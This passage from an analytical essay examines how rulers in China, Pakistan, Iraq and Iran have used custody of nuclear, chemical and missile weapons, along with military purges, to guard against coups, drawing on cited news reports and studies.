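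In January 2026 investigators turned to the Commission's other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and to Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Both had fought against Vietnam, an experience few serving Chinese generals share (Li, *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*, 2026). The legislature removed them from the state version of the Commission on 28 August. Xinhua announced on 21 September that the party had expelled them and that their cases would go to military prosecutors (*Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military*, 2026).

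The party's Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions on 29 October, according to the Chinese text of its communique. The Commission had investigated 16 of those expelled, including Zhang and Liu. The others included Yuan Jie, a former head of one of the two missile-building groups, and Yu Jianfeng, who had run the state nuclear company.

That leaves Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, on the Commission. *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026) reports that the October meeting also promoted him to the Politburo. He became known for enforcing discipline in the armed forces, but he spent much of his earlier career as a political officer in the missile force. Xi evidently does not consider a missile background disqualifying.

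Li cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that China probably purged more than 100 senior commanders between 2022 and February 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (2026) calls it China's biggest military purge in half a century. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that, below the top level, newly promoted generals have taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers appear to fill many other senior posts.

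### Why they fell

Corruption in procurement is the best-supported explanation, at least for the removals of 2023. The request for tips covered almost exactly the years when Li Shangfu ran the purchasing department, and executives from the missile makers were removed along with the generals. The US Defense Department's December 2024 report on China's military linked some of the removals to possible fraud in the building of missile silos.

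That January, Bloomberg had cited people familiar with American intelligence as saying that some missiles contained water instead of fuel and that silos in western China had lids that did not work properly. Outside analysts were sceptical about the water. China's newer silo missiles burn solid fuel, and "water-injected" is Chinese slang for anything padded or adulterated, so somebody may have taken a figure of speech literally. The faulty lids are easier to believe, because China was building hundreds of silos very quickly.

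A court case from August 2026 shows how money could enter such projects. Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy head of the defence industry regulator, got ten years in prison for taking more than 55 million yuan (about $8 million) between 2008 and 2025, according to Reuters' *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026). He had once directed the regulator's centre for reviewing military projects, and he helped people with official approvals and investments. The Supreme People's Court's notice adds that he took some of the money after he retired, when he used his old connections to influence officials still in office. Neither account mentions the Rocket Force.

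There is much less evidence that officers leaked secrets. In October 2022 the China Aerospace Studies Institute published a detailed directory of the Rocket Force, listing its bases, brigades and many of their commanders. The institute worked from published material, so it did not need a leak, though some observers thought Beijing must have gone looking for the source. The July 2023 request for tips covered leaked information on projects and military units, which makes the suspicion a little more plausible.

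In January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had accused Zhang Youxia of something more serious, passing data on China's nuclear weapons to the United States. The official findings in September included bribes, cliques and neglect of duty, but no leak. A government might well keep such a charge secret, but nobody has published evidence for it.

Others see a struggle between factions. Wang Youqun (2026), a commentator hostile to the party, argues that He Weidong was Xi's most trusted general, because Xi had raised him to the Politburo and the Commission in one step. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) describes Zhang Youxia as another close ally of Xi. The party has also expelled Zhong Shaojun, Xi's longtime aide. Since the purge took all three, it was more than Xi's camp removing its enemies.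 Xi's followers may have been fighting one another, or he may have turned on any group that grew too strong. Most detailed accounts of such a struggle come from unnamed insiders and outlets that oppose the party, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

Official statements accuse the generals of disloyalty. Xinhua wrote that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli had "formed self-serving cliques" and had been disloyal and dishonest to the party. The party's 2024 statement on Wei Fenghe said he had failed in loyalty. But party investigators use words like these about many corrupt officials, and the published statements do not allege a coup plot. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) praises Xi for removing "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military". That passage covers his whole time in power, though, so it is weak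 evidence about the missile force.

The timing of a purge does not prove fear of a coup either. Sudduth found in a later study (2017) that dictators tend to purge when the risk of a coup is low, because they can do so more safely then. A ruler who expected his generals to strike soon would take a large risk by arresting them one after another over three years.

Most of these explanations are compatible. The Chinese version of the September statement describes the two men's political and economic problems as "intertwined", and the charge of taking bribes for promotions is an example. A general who sells promotions makes money and also fills the army with officers who owe their careers to him instead of to Xi. Investigators can accurately call that corruption, and Xi can regard it as the start of a rival power base. Wu quotes Mingda Qiu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thinks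 Xi sees corruption and indiscipline as "existential challenges" for the party. Corrupt officers are also easier for foreign intelligence services to bribe.

Two of the explanations conflict, because faulty silos cannot be the real reason Li Yuchao fell if corruption was only a pretext for removing him. The evidence about arms executives and the purchasing investigation makes it unlikely that corruption was only a pretext in 2023. The charges published by 2025 and 2026 put more weight on cliques and promotions, which makes the political explanations more convincing.

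### What an outsider gives the ruler

An officer who has spent thirty years in the missile force knows hundreds of its people. He has trained some and done favours for others, and he knows which ones can keep a secret, so he would know whom to approach if he were plotting a coup. Wang Houbin had no such network when he arrived from the navy, and the missile officers had no particular reason to risk their lives for him.

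Xi also chose the commissar from a different service, so Wang and Xu Xisheng had less shared history. In the earlier example of two custodians, this would lower *r*, their tendency to make the same choice about a plot. Outsiders are also useful to investigators, because they did not sign the old contracts and have little reason to hide problems with them.

The advantage shrinks with time, since a new commander makes appointments and gains followers of his own. He may also already have a patron outside the force. Miao Hua had been the navy's political commissar before he took charge of senior promotions, and the purge announced in October 2025 included Miao, Wang and the navy's commissar at the time. No published charge links Wang's offence to Miao. But if Wang did owe his rise to Miao, Xi had replaced ties inside the missile force with a tie to a member of the Commission. That could be worse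 for a ruler, because a patron at that level can protect several commanders in different services.

Outsiders also know less about the job. A naval officer who takes over a nuclear missile force has to rely on his deputies and base commanders to tell him whether the silos work and the crews are ready. After July 2023, those subordinates had seen investigators take away their superiors, possibly over defects in the equipment they were supposed to report on. Some would have become more honest, but others had a strong reason to hide defects, which a commander from the navy was less likely to notice.

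### Effects on readiness

In its 2024 report, the US Defense Department said the removals may have disrupted China's progress towards its 2027 military goals. But it also judged that the investigations had probably led the Rocket Force to repair its silos, which would have made the silo force more ready than before. In its 2025 report, the department again expected short-term disruption but thought the armed forces could become more capable if the campaign dealt with the causes of corruption.

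Bloomberg's sources went further, saying that corruption had weakened the military enough to make Xi less likely to consider major military action in the next few years. The political scientist Taylor Fravel was more cautious, arguing in 2025 that Chinese leaders had gone to war before with forces in poor shape, for example against Vietnam in 1979, because they thought the political reasons were strong enough.

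The Rocket Force's only public test under Wang Houbin came in September 2024, when it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. It was China's first such launch over the open ocean since 1980, and the missile appears to have worked. But the crew had time to prepare and used a mobile launcher, so the test provides little evidence about the silos or how the force would perform after an attack.

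The damage to leadership is easier to see than the damage to equipment. In three years the force lost two serving commanders and several of the officers who might have succeeded them. The Commission that must order any nuclear launch has only two members left, Xi and a specialist in discipline. These losses matter most in a crisis, when Xi would need someone to tell him that a plan was not going to work.

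### Why central storage was not enough

The Rocket Force commander commands both the warhead store and the missile brigades, so separate custody does little to restrain him. Replacing him is a way to protect the system at his level, where custody is no longer separate.

Separate storage also does not fix the problems that probably set off the purge, such as silo lids that don't open and officers who sell promotions.

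Fear about nuclear weapons poorly explains the purge as a whole. Of the nine officers the party expelled in October 2025, only Wang Houbin had a post in the Rocket Force. The others included the head of the paramilitary police and the commander of the forces facing Taiwan. Xi seems to want reliable men throughout the armed forces, including the nuclear force.

So keeping warheads separate from missiles does not seem to have made Xi trust his commanders much. If anything, Kristensen and colleagues suggest that distrust is helping to preserve the separation. If Xi ever puts warheads on the new silo missiles in peacetime, he will depend more on his officers and on any coded locks.

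Purges may also weaken a protection that worked in the Soviet Union, where a base head dared to refuse General Kulikov's spoken order for warheads. A Chinese custodian who has seen more than 100 senior officers purged may be very reluctant to refuse anything that looks like an order from above, which makes Xi safer only if the order really comes from him.

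## Pakistan, where the army is both custodian and ruler

Pakistan, like China, stores its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, but soldiers control both. Soldiers have also ruled the country for long periods, and when they haven't, elected prime ministers have had little say over the weapons. Separate storage can hardly be meant to protect those prime ministers from the army, and it is less clear whom it does protect.

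*Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, by Feroz Hassan Khan (2019), gives a detailed public account. Khan is a retired brigadier who handled arms control in the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages and guards the arsenal. He relies partly on briefings by its former officials, so his praise for the system's peacetime efficiency carries less weight than his history of who has controlled it.

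### How the army came to hold the weapons

According to Khan, civilians fully controlled the nuclear programme only under Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who led the country from the early 1970s. The army overthrew Bhutto in 1977, and General Zia-ul-Haq supervised the programme as both president and army chief until he died in 1988. The next president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, a civilian, supervised the programme himself, while the army chief made sure that the work continued. Benazir Bhutto and Nawaz Sharif, who alternated as prime minister, had only nominal control.

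In July 1993 the president and Sharif resigned after a struggle over their powers. Before leaving, the president handed all nuclear matters to the army chief, General Abdul Waheed. Voters elected a new government that autumn, but authority over the programme stayed with the army.

Elected leaders did take part in the decision to test nuclear weapons in May 1998. The prime minister chaired the cabinet's defence committee, which debated the matter over several meetings.

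### The coup of October 1999

Seventeen months after the tests, Sharif tried to dismiss his army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, and the army removed Sharif instead. Unlike the rebel generals in Algiers in 1961, who would have had to fly a force across the desert to get hold of a nuclear device, Musharraf did not have to send anyone. The army had directed the programme since 1993, and the Strategic Plans Division had been working since early 1999 at the armed forces' joint headquarters, which Musharraf headed as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee.

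Little else is publicly known about control of the arsenal during the coup. Khan mentions no dispute over the weapons and no change of custodian. It is unclear who guarded the stores that night or how close to complete the weapons inside were. The formal Command Authority did not exist until four months later.

The coup therefore did not test separate custody, because its leader was already in charge of the warheads. It also does not show that the weapons helped him, since the army had taken power in much the same way in 1958 and 1977, before it had a bomb.

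### The system of 1999 to 2010

The National Command Authority, which Musharraf announced in February 2000, decides nuclear policy and whether to use the weapons. Since 2010 the prime minister has chaired it, and the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, finance and the interior have sat on it with the military chiefs. It has two committees. One deals with deploying and using the weapons, and its deputy chairman is the foreign minister. The other oversees their development, and until 2025 its deputy chairman was the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a four-star officer who coordinated the three services.

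The Strategic Plans Division is the Authority's secretariat. A three-star army general heads it, with more than 100 officers from all three services under him. They plan nuclear operations, develop weapons, manage budgets, handle arms-control diplomacy and direct policy on civilian nuclear energy. Khan considers the division unlike anything in another nuclear state.

The army, navy and air force each had a strategic command, which trained the crews and looked after their equipment. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs had operational control of these forces. He also had the Strategic Plans Division under him, so he commanded both the warheads and the forces that would deliver them.

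Custody was separate below him. In peacetime the crews train with their missiles and aircraft in their own garrisons, while the Division's security arm keeps the warheads in its stores. A missile commander who wanted a warhead would have to win over guards who answer to a different headquarters. Khan thinks the weapons probably also need codes and that two or three people must act together to use one.

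The Division also screens the people who work with the weapons. Pakistani officials say it repeatedly checks these workers' backgrounds, finances, and political and religious views. Most of what outsiders know about the guards and the screening comes from the Division itself, so there is little independent evidence of how well either works.

The Division operated for about eight years before it had a legal basis. Musharraf gave it one by ordinance in December 2007, and parliament turned the ordinance into the National Command Authority Act in 2010.

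### Whom the system guards against

India is the main enemy, and its missiles could destroy the stores, so Pakistan would face the always-never dilemma in any crisis. Khan sets out three things the Command Authority could do:

- It could send out fully assembled weapons, with partial predelegation. Field commanders would then have standing instructions to follow if communications failed.
- It could send out the components separately, for crews to assemble on its order.
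- It could leave everything in storage.

Leaving the weapons in storage is the safest option but weakens deterrence. Khan thinks Pakistan is highly unlikely to rely on separate components, because the weapons might not be ready in time after a surprise attack. That leaves the first option for a serious war, although Pakistani officials insist that control will stay central under all conditions. The pressure is greatest for the Nasr, a missile that Pakistan introduced in 2011, because its range is only 60 to 70 km and it has to be near the front to be useful.

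The guards and the screening are meant to protect against militants and disloyal staff. The worst known breach came from a senior insider, the scientist A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Feroz Khan blames loose oversight and writes that Musharraf's new system took several years to bring the problem under control. The army directed nuclear policy during much of this trade, so military control did not by itself keep the programme secure.

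Many Pakistani officers also suspect that the United States might try to seize or disable the warheads if the state began to collapse. That fear grew in 2011, when American commandos flew deep into Pakistan and killed Osama bin Laden.

Elected politicians threaten the army's control in a different way, because they could lawfully take it over. Sharif's party promised in its 2013 manifesto to reform the Command Authority system, but left it unchanged after winning the election. Feroz Khan writes that parliament avoids the subject because it is so sensitive. In September 2019, he knew of no public information that the Authority had formally met to assess changes in nuclear policy during Imran Khan's first year as prime minister.

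Keeping the weapons from civilians can strengthen the army even if no one makes a threat. A prime minister who depends on the Division for nearly every fact about the arsenal cannot easily question its budget or the army's view of India. The army's idea of a nuclear emergency also extends to domestic politics. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the head of the Division, listed four conditions that could lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons, and one was an enemy stirring up unrest inside the country.

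The army may also gain support abroad, because governments that fear losing track of Pakistani warheads have a reason to prefer a strong army, whatever they think of its role in politics. This is plausible, but it is hard to show that such support kept any particular general in power. India's civilians worried about giving their officers this kind of leverage and kept custody of the weapons themselves, which Pakistan's civilians never had the chance to do after 1977.

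### The 27th Amendment

In November 2025, Pakistan's 27th Constitutional Amendment changed the top of this system. It abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs and created a Chief of Defence Forces, a post the army chief holds alongside his own. The cabinet approved the bill on 8 November and the president signed it five days later, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). Field Marshal Asim Munir, army chief since 2022, became the first Chief of Defence Forces on 4 December.

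The amendment also created the post of Commander of the National Strategic Command. According to an article in South Asian Voices, an online magazine on South Asian security, this officer takes over the three services' strategic commands and reports to Munir. On 24 July 2026, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif promoted the army's chief of general staff, Aamer Raza, to four-star general and gave him the post.

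The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank, appoints him Commander National* (2026) reports that the prime minister appoints the commander for three years on the recommendation of the army chief, who is also Chief of Defence Forces. The prime minister can reappoint the commander once, again on the army chief's recommendation, and nobody can challenge these decisions in court. The News adds that the commander must be an army general, which excludes navy and air force officers.

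| Role | Until November 2025 | Under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the Command Authority | Prime minister | Prime minister |
| Officer over the Strategic Plans Division, which holds the warheads | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Army chief |
| Officer over the services' nuclear forces | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Commander of the National Strategic Command, under the army chief |
| Lowest officer who commands both | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Army chief, or possibly the new commander |

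The old chairman had nuclear responsibilities but hardly any troops. The army chief, the officer best able to carry out a coup, therefore did not formally oversee the weapons unless he held both posts, as Musharraf did in 1999. This separation was weak even before the amendment ended it, because the chairman usually came from the army and, according to South Asian Voices, army chiefs had taken the lead in joint military matters by 2022.

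### The laws of August 2026

On 20 August 2026, Parliament passed two laws to put the amendment into effect. The opposition boycotted the vote. Andreopoulos writes in *For Pakistan’s army, with greater power comes greater impunity* that the legislation went from cabinet approval to the president's signature in a single day.

The Defence Forces Act gives Munir operational command of all three services. The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026) reports that he can also dismiss or retire military personnel, except those holding posts under Article 243 of the constitution. That exception probably covers the naval and air chiefs and the new nuclear commander.

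The Command Authority still exists. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) mostly replaces the 2010 Act's mentions of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs with the army chief, as Chief of Defence Forces. This may improve the civilians' position on paper. The prime minister and four ministers used to sit with four military chiefs, and Munir now holds two of those four posts. Unless the new commander has taken the spare seat, the Authority now has five civilians and three chiefs, plus the head of the Division as secretary.

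Khan writes that the 2010 Act lets the prime minister delegate all or some of the Authority's powers to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs or the head of the Division. If that provision still stands, the prime minister can now delegate them to Munir, which could be the more important consequence of the swap.

Parliament backdated the change to 27 November 2025, when the chairman's office ended. For almost nine months, the 2010 Act had therefore assigned nuclear duties to an office that no longer existed. There is no sign that anyone lost control of the arsenal. As in the Division's early years, the army was running the system before the law provided for it.

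### How much has changed?

South Asian Voices comes closest to the view that authority over the use of nuclear weapons has changed little. It describes the amendment mainly as transferring the chairman's job as nuclear manager to the new commander. The prime minister keeps the chair, and nothing in the reported provisions lets Munir order a nuclear strike on his own. Khan's history supports this view for a less comforting reason. If the military has effectively run nuclear policy since 1977, civilians had little authority over use to lose.

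The South Asian Voices article also favors the new arrangement. It predicts that a single chain of command will reduce the risk of bureaucratic divisions causing escalation. It adds that a separate army rocket force will carry out long-range conventional strikes, which should make it easier to tell a conventional missile unit from a nuclear one. But a ruler trying to prevent coups would want to keep divisions much like these bureaucratic ones.

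Chatham House argues that control of the arsenal has become personal. It says Munir now has "full command" of the Strategic Plans Division, and that his term has restarted and runs to 2030. He also has lifetime immunity from prosecution. Parliament needs a two-thirds majority to remove him, but only a simple majority to remove the prime minister. Andreopoulos also doubts that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif has much real power over Munir.

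These readings are compatible, because one is about who has the right to order a strike and the other is about who chooses and commands the people who would carry it out. The second probably matters more in Pakistan, because a prime minister who refused to authorise a launch would be relying on Munir and his nominee to respect that refusal.

### Coup-proofing for whom?

The system does not protect an elected prime minister against a coup. The army has both the nuclear weapons and the troops, and it needed only the troops to remove the prime minister in 1999. The 27th Amendment leaves Shehbaz Sharif more exposed than his predecessors because he can no longer turn to a separate chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

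The system protects the army's position mainly against politicians who might lawfully reduce it. That is valuable to the generals, but it is not coup-proofing, because lawfully reducing the army's power is not a coup. Munir's rise was not a coup either. Andreopoulos contrasts it with the coups of 1958, 1977 and 1999, when generals pushed the civilian government aside, and argues that working through civilian institutions has made military dominance more durable.

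The best argument for calling separate storage coup-proofing is that it protects the army chief, assumed to be the real ruler, from other officers. It keeps missile commanders from having usable weapons in peacetime. Munir recommends who commands the nuclear forces, and he can dismiss nearly anyone below him. An army chief has reason to want such protection. In 1995 the authorities arrested a group of officers for plotting against both Benazir Bhutto's government and General Waheed, the army chief to whom the president had given the nuclear programme two years earlier.

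But no direct evidence shows that Munir sought these powers because he feared his colleagues. Pakistan had fought a short conflict with India in May 2025, and officers had debated for years whether to have a single defence chief. A ruler worried mainly about plots might also have avoided giving one general all the nuclear delivery forces. The Army Act's rules on removal do not apply to that general, so Munir could find it hard to remove him quickly if they fell out.

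Munir's nuclear powers also belong to his office, so the next army chief will inherit them. Musharraf's were tied to his office too. His ordinance of December 2007 made the president chairman of the Command Authority, just as he was leaving the army to stay on as a civilian president. He had to resign the following August, and the chairmanship passed to Asif Zardari, a civilian politician, who gave it to the prime minister.

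## Giving the whole weapon to a loyal force in Iraq and Iran

Instead of dividing the weapon, a ruler who distrusts his army can give both the warheads and the missiles to a separate force he trusts. In Pakistan one officer also commands both, but the army itself holds them. Iran since its 1979 revolution is a good example of the loyal-force design, although it has no known nuclear weapons and the weapons in question are ballistic missiles with conventional warheads. Iraq under Saddam Hussein fits the design badly, despite first appearances, because most of the evidence puts its chemical and biological weapons with the ordinary armed forces.

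In the earlier example of two custodians whose decisions were partly correlated, plotters got a usable weapon 5.5% of the time and the ruler's own order failed about 4% of the time. With a single force, the ruler's order fails only 2% of the time, so the single force does better on both counts if its chance of joining a plot is below 5.5%. That chance would have to be below 1% for the single force to be safer against plotters than two independent custodians.

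But how likely a loyal force is to join a plot depends on who is behind it. Men recruited to protect a ruler from the army are unlikely to help the army overthrow him, though they may act differently when he dies or threatens their position.

### Saddam's Special Security Organization

Husayn Kamil, Saddam's cousin and son-in-law, built up the Special Security Organization in the 1980s, and Saddam's son Qusay later ran it. It recruited largely from around Tikrit, Saddam's home town, and from tribes close to his own, so many of its officers could expect to lose their jobs, and perhaps their lives, if he fell.

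After the American-led invasion of 2003, investigators under Charles Duelfer searched Iraq for banned weapons and interviewed the people who had made them. They published their findings in the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), usually called the Duelfer report. The report lists Qusay as the Organization's member of Iraq's National Security Council, alongside the heads of three other security services. The investigators found that the council was less important than its name suggests, because the directors took most problems straight to Saddam and did not have to go through the defence ministry.

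The Organization was a security service with little heavy equipment. Saddam's real counterweight to the army was the Republican Guard, a palace guard that he expanded during the war with Iran (1980–88) into several divisions with tanks and artillery. He kept those divisions out of central Baghdad, where a smaller Special Republican Guard protected him. The Special Security Organization watched the officers of both. Saddam had reason to watch these troops, since in 1990 his government uncovered a plot involving Republican Guard officers from the Jubur tribe.

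### Who held the chemical and biological weapons?

Iraq's security services, which Saddam trusted, ran the first weapons programme but could not produce the weapons. An institute for chemical and biological research, founded in 1974, belonged on paper to the higher education ministry, but UNMOVIC, the last UN inspection body in Iraq, found that a state security organ supervised it. The government closed the institute in 1978 for poor results and, according to the Iraq Survey Group, also for mismanagement and fraud. In June 1981 the defence ministry started its own programme, Project 922, which made chemical agents, filled munitions with them and stored the munitions.

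Iraq's regular forces then fired or dropped more than 100,000 chemical munitions on Iranian troops and on Iraq's own Kurdish population. That took ordinary artillery units and air squadrons, so no small security service could have kept the stockpile to itself. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nascent Nuclear Doctrine* (2003) describes a captured manual on how to use nuclear weapons in war, which the defence ministry published in July 1988 with the chief of staff's signature. Since the army's own planners wrote it, Saddam Hussein probably did not intend to keep nuclear weapons from the army.

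By the time it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had deployed 1,000 binary chemical bombs and 50 chemical warheads for the al-Husayn, a missile with a range of 650 km. Technicians filled a binary weapon with one ingredient of a nerve agent and sent the other with it in jerry cans, for crews to pour in before use. Separating the ingredients gave Saddam no extra control over the weapons, because both travelled together. Iraq more likely separated them because its nerve agent spoiled quickly in storage.

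Iraq also had biological weapons ready. According to the Washington Institute, it later said it had filled 100 bombs with botulinum toxin. It also admitted to having 25 missile warheads with biological agents. In January 1991 it spread these weapons across four sites.

The best evidence about custody is a recording from that month, which American forces captured in 2003. Saddam asks whether the chemical and biological weapons are available to the people who would have to use them. Husayn Kamil, citing the defence minister's latest report, answers that chemical warheads are ready at air bases, where the staff know how to arm them. He adds that, according to the report, the army has other munitions for its artillery and rockets. He had run both the Special Security Organization and the weapons industry, but he does not say that the Organization holds the weapons.

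| Weapons or materials | Who probably held them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical shells and short-range rockets | Army | Good: years of battlefield use and the recording |
| Chemical bombs | Air force | Good: years of use and the recording |
| 50 chemical missile warheads | Air bases or the missile force | Fair: the recording and accounts of launch orders |
| Biological bombs and 25 missile warheads | Unclear | Weak: the sites are known, but not who controlled them |
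| Documents and some missile parts, after the war | Security services | Good: Iraqi admissions to inspectors |

The Organization may have had men at the biological sites or with the missile units, as it did with the Republican Guard. It would then have been watching them, as the KGB did inside the Soviet armed forces. The idea that the Organization had custody before the ceasefire is inferred mostly from what it did later and from Husayn Kamil's two jobs.

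### Permission to fire if Baghdad was destroyed

Saddam worried about nuclear attack before he invaded Kuwait. In mid-1990 he told his advisers that America, Britain or Israel might use atomic weapons against him, according to recordings that Iddon describes in *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*. "The only thing I have are chemical and biological weapons," he said, adding that he would have to use them.

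In 1995 Iraqi officials told UN inspectors that Saddam Hussein had given commanders advance authority to launch chemical and biological warheads if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad (United Nations, 1995). MERIP (1995), a Middle East research group, reported that the targets were enemy capitals and troops.

Saddam feared plots, yet he used predelegation, which Soviet leaders had rejected. The condition he attached makes this less surprising, because a nuclear strike on Baghdad would probably have killed him, and he would then have had no coup to fear. The risk of a coup came before any strike, when the commanders already had to hold weapons they could fire on the day. There is no sign that Iraqi warheads had coded locks. The commanders could have fired them at once and lacked only permission.

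The January 1991 recording suggests a tighter arrangement than predelegation. Saddam says that if his commanders cannot hear his voice, they will hear someone else's and can take the order from that person. Passing authority to a deputy keeps the decision in one person's hands instead of leaving each commander to judge whether the condition has been met. Iraq may have had both arrangements, with predelegation as the last resort if the deputy died too.

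The inspectors doubted that Iraq planned to use the weapons only in retaliation. They pointed out that advance permission for one case did not rule out using them in others, and some Iraqi documents showed chemical weapons deployed for a surprise attack. Iraqi officials also had a motive to stress retaliation, because it sounded more defensible.

The Iraq Survey Group assessed that Saddam thought the deployed weapons, and the delegated authority to use them, had helped to keep American troops from advancing to Baghdad. This is hard to reconcile with the orders as Iraq described them. A conventional attack would not have met the condition for using the weapons, and permission that the Americans did not know about could not have deterred them. Either the real orders were broader, or Saddam later overestimated their effect.

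Iraq never carried out these orders. It fired dozens of missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, but none is known to have carried a chemical or biological warhead. The US Department of Defense's *Scuds and Chemical and Biological Weapons* mentions a report from that January in which the CIA doubted that Iraq had mastered the fuses. If the CIA was right, Saddam had delegated authority to use weapons that might not have worked.

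### What the security services hid

The ceasefire required Iraq to give up these weapons under UN supervision. In early April 1991 its leaders decided to hide many of them instead. UNSCOM (1998), the UN body that inspected Iraq until the end of that year, counted 75 chemical and biological missile warheads, of which Iraq had declared 30 and kept 45. Other accounts give the same total, made up of 50 chemical and 25 biological warheads. Iraq declared no biological weapons.

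Iraq probably hid finished weapons for only a few months. After an intrusive nuclear inspection in late June, Saddam ordered Mahmud Faraj Bilal, a former deputy head of the chemical programme, to destroy the hidden weapons. Bilal told the Iraq Survey Group about the order after 2003, and the Group judged that Iraq had carried it out. Saddam's choice of a technical man fits the other evidence about who knew how to handle the weapons.

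The security services kept the knowledge needed to start again. That summer, on orders from a "high authority", the directors of weapons sites packed their most important documents and gave them to representatives of "special security organizations". The UN report uses the plural, so it may mean more than the Special Security Organization. According to the Washington Institute, UNSCOM later concluded that the Presidential Secretariat had directed the concealment through four services, including the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard.

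The men who collected the documents brought no written orders and gave no receipts. A Soviet depot head once refused a spoken order for warheads from the chief of the General Staff, but no Iraqi site director is reported to have refused these men. Informal handovers suit a loyal force, whose authority comes from being close to the ruler, but they also make it hard for the ruler to check what the force has taken.

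Saddam had trusted Husayn Kamil with both the weapons industry and his own security, but in August 1995 Husayn Kamil fled to Jordan and became the most damaging defector Iraq ever had. Days later, Iraqi officials led inspectors to a farm they said was his, where a locked chicken house contained more than half a million pages of documents and some missile parts. He may have been hoarding the government's secrets, or his former colleagues may have planted the documents there to blame him. With no receipts, inspectors had little chance of finding out which.

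Saddam's other son, Uday, led a militia called the Fedayeen Saddam. In 2003 one of his officers asked a former nerve agent specialist to make chemical agent, but the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq obtained any. It is unclear whether Saddam knew about the request. Where a ruler relies on loyal forces, his relatives can try to acquire such weapons, and few officials can refuse them.

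### How Iran's Guard got the missiles

Iran's new leaders created the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps in 1979 because they did not trust the army they had inherited from the Shah. Its officers had served the monarchy, and in 1953 soldiers had helped overthrow an elected prime minister. The constitution assigns the army to defend the country and the Guard to defend the revolution. In July 1980 the government broke up a plot by officers who planned to fly from Nojeh air base and bomb the home of the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini.

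The Guard got its missiles during the war with Iraq. Iraq was firing missiles at Iranian cities, and Iran had nothing to match them until it obtained Soviet-designed Scuds from Libya. A Guard unit fired the first of these in March 1985. That September Khomeini told the Guard to form its own ground, air and naval forces. The Guard's air force, which became the Aerospace Force in 2009, took over the missiles.

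After the Nojeh plot, the clerics had good reason not to give long-range weapons to the regular air force. But the Guard was also building its own arms industry and foreign contacts, and may have kept what it had helped to obtain. Both explanations could be true.

The regular army kept most of the country's combat aircraft, its larger warships and submarines, and a big ground force. It also has drones and some short-range guided missiles, so the Guard has a monopoly only on longer-range missiles. The Guard stores, maintains and fires its missiles itself, and no outside body has custody of the warheads.

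### Firing without the commanders

Israel's attack on 13 June 2025 tested this system. It opened a twelve-day war and killed many of Iran's senior commanders, including Hossein Salami, who led the Guard; Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led its Aerospace Force; and Mohammad Bagheri, chief of staff of all the armed forces. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei quickly appointed successors, and the Guard fired ballistic missiles at Israel that same night.

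The missile force could evidently fight without its top commanders. That does not prove its crews had predelegated authority, because Khamenei was alive and could still give orders. The force responded quickly partly because its missiles carried conventional warheads, over which a leader can accept looser control than he would over nuclear ones.

A harder test came on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *Iran's new leader, still silent, was elevated by the Revolutionary Guards* that second-tier commanders took over from the dead generals. The Guard kept firing missiles during the eight days Iran had no supreme leader.

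A council of three was standing in for the leader. On 7 March one of its members, President Masoud Pezeshkian, apologised to the Arab states of the Gulf for Iran's attacks and announced that the council had decided to stop them. Senior Guard commanders were furious, and he had to back down. Two days later Iran was hitting oil and water facilities in the region, according to Fortune (2026).

This episode is the best evidence of what can go wrong with the loyal-force design. The Guard held the missiles, although the council had the better legal claim to decide how Iran used them. The council had no separate custodian to withhold the warheads, and the regular army had no comparable weapons to carry out a different policy. Even a separate custodian might have sided with the Guard, because Pezeshkian was politically weak.

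### The Guard picks a leader

Under Iran's constitution, the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chooses the supreme leader. Fassihi (2026), in *Intrigue, Power Plays and Rivalries*, reconstructs the choice made in March 2026 from interviews with twelve people, including officials, clerics and Guard members. Khamenei had given his advisers the names of three possible successors, and his son Mojtaba was not among them. The Guard's generals wanted Mojtaba, who had built close ties with the commanders just below the top while running his father's office.

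Mojtaba won a first, virtual vote on 3 March. Ali Larijani, the head of the Supreme National Security Council, stopped the announcement, saying it would put Mojtaba's life at risk. He later argued that a virtual vote was invalid. Two aides to the dead leader, Ali Khamenei, then told the Assembly's leadership that he had opposed a hereditary succession, and they produced a written will to that effect. One cleric on Mojtaba's side compared these efforts to a coup.

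The generals pushed the Assembly to vote again immediately. Hossein Taeb, a former head of the Guard's intelligence service, called all 88 members and told them that voting for Mojtaba was a religious duty. On 8 March Mojtaba got 59 votes, the smallest number that makes two-thirds of 88. An Assembly member said on television that 85–90% of those taking part had backed him. If both figures are right, between 66 and 69 members voted.

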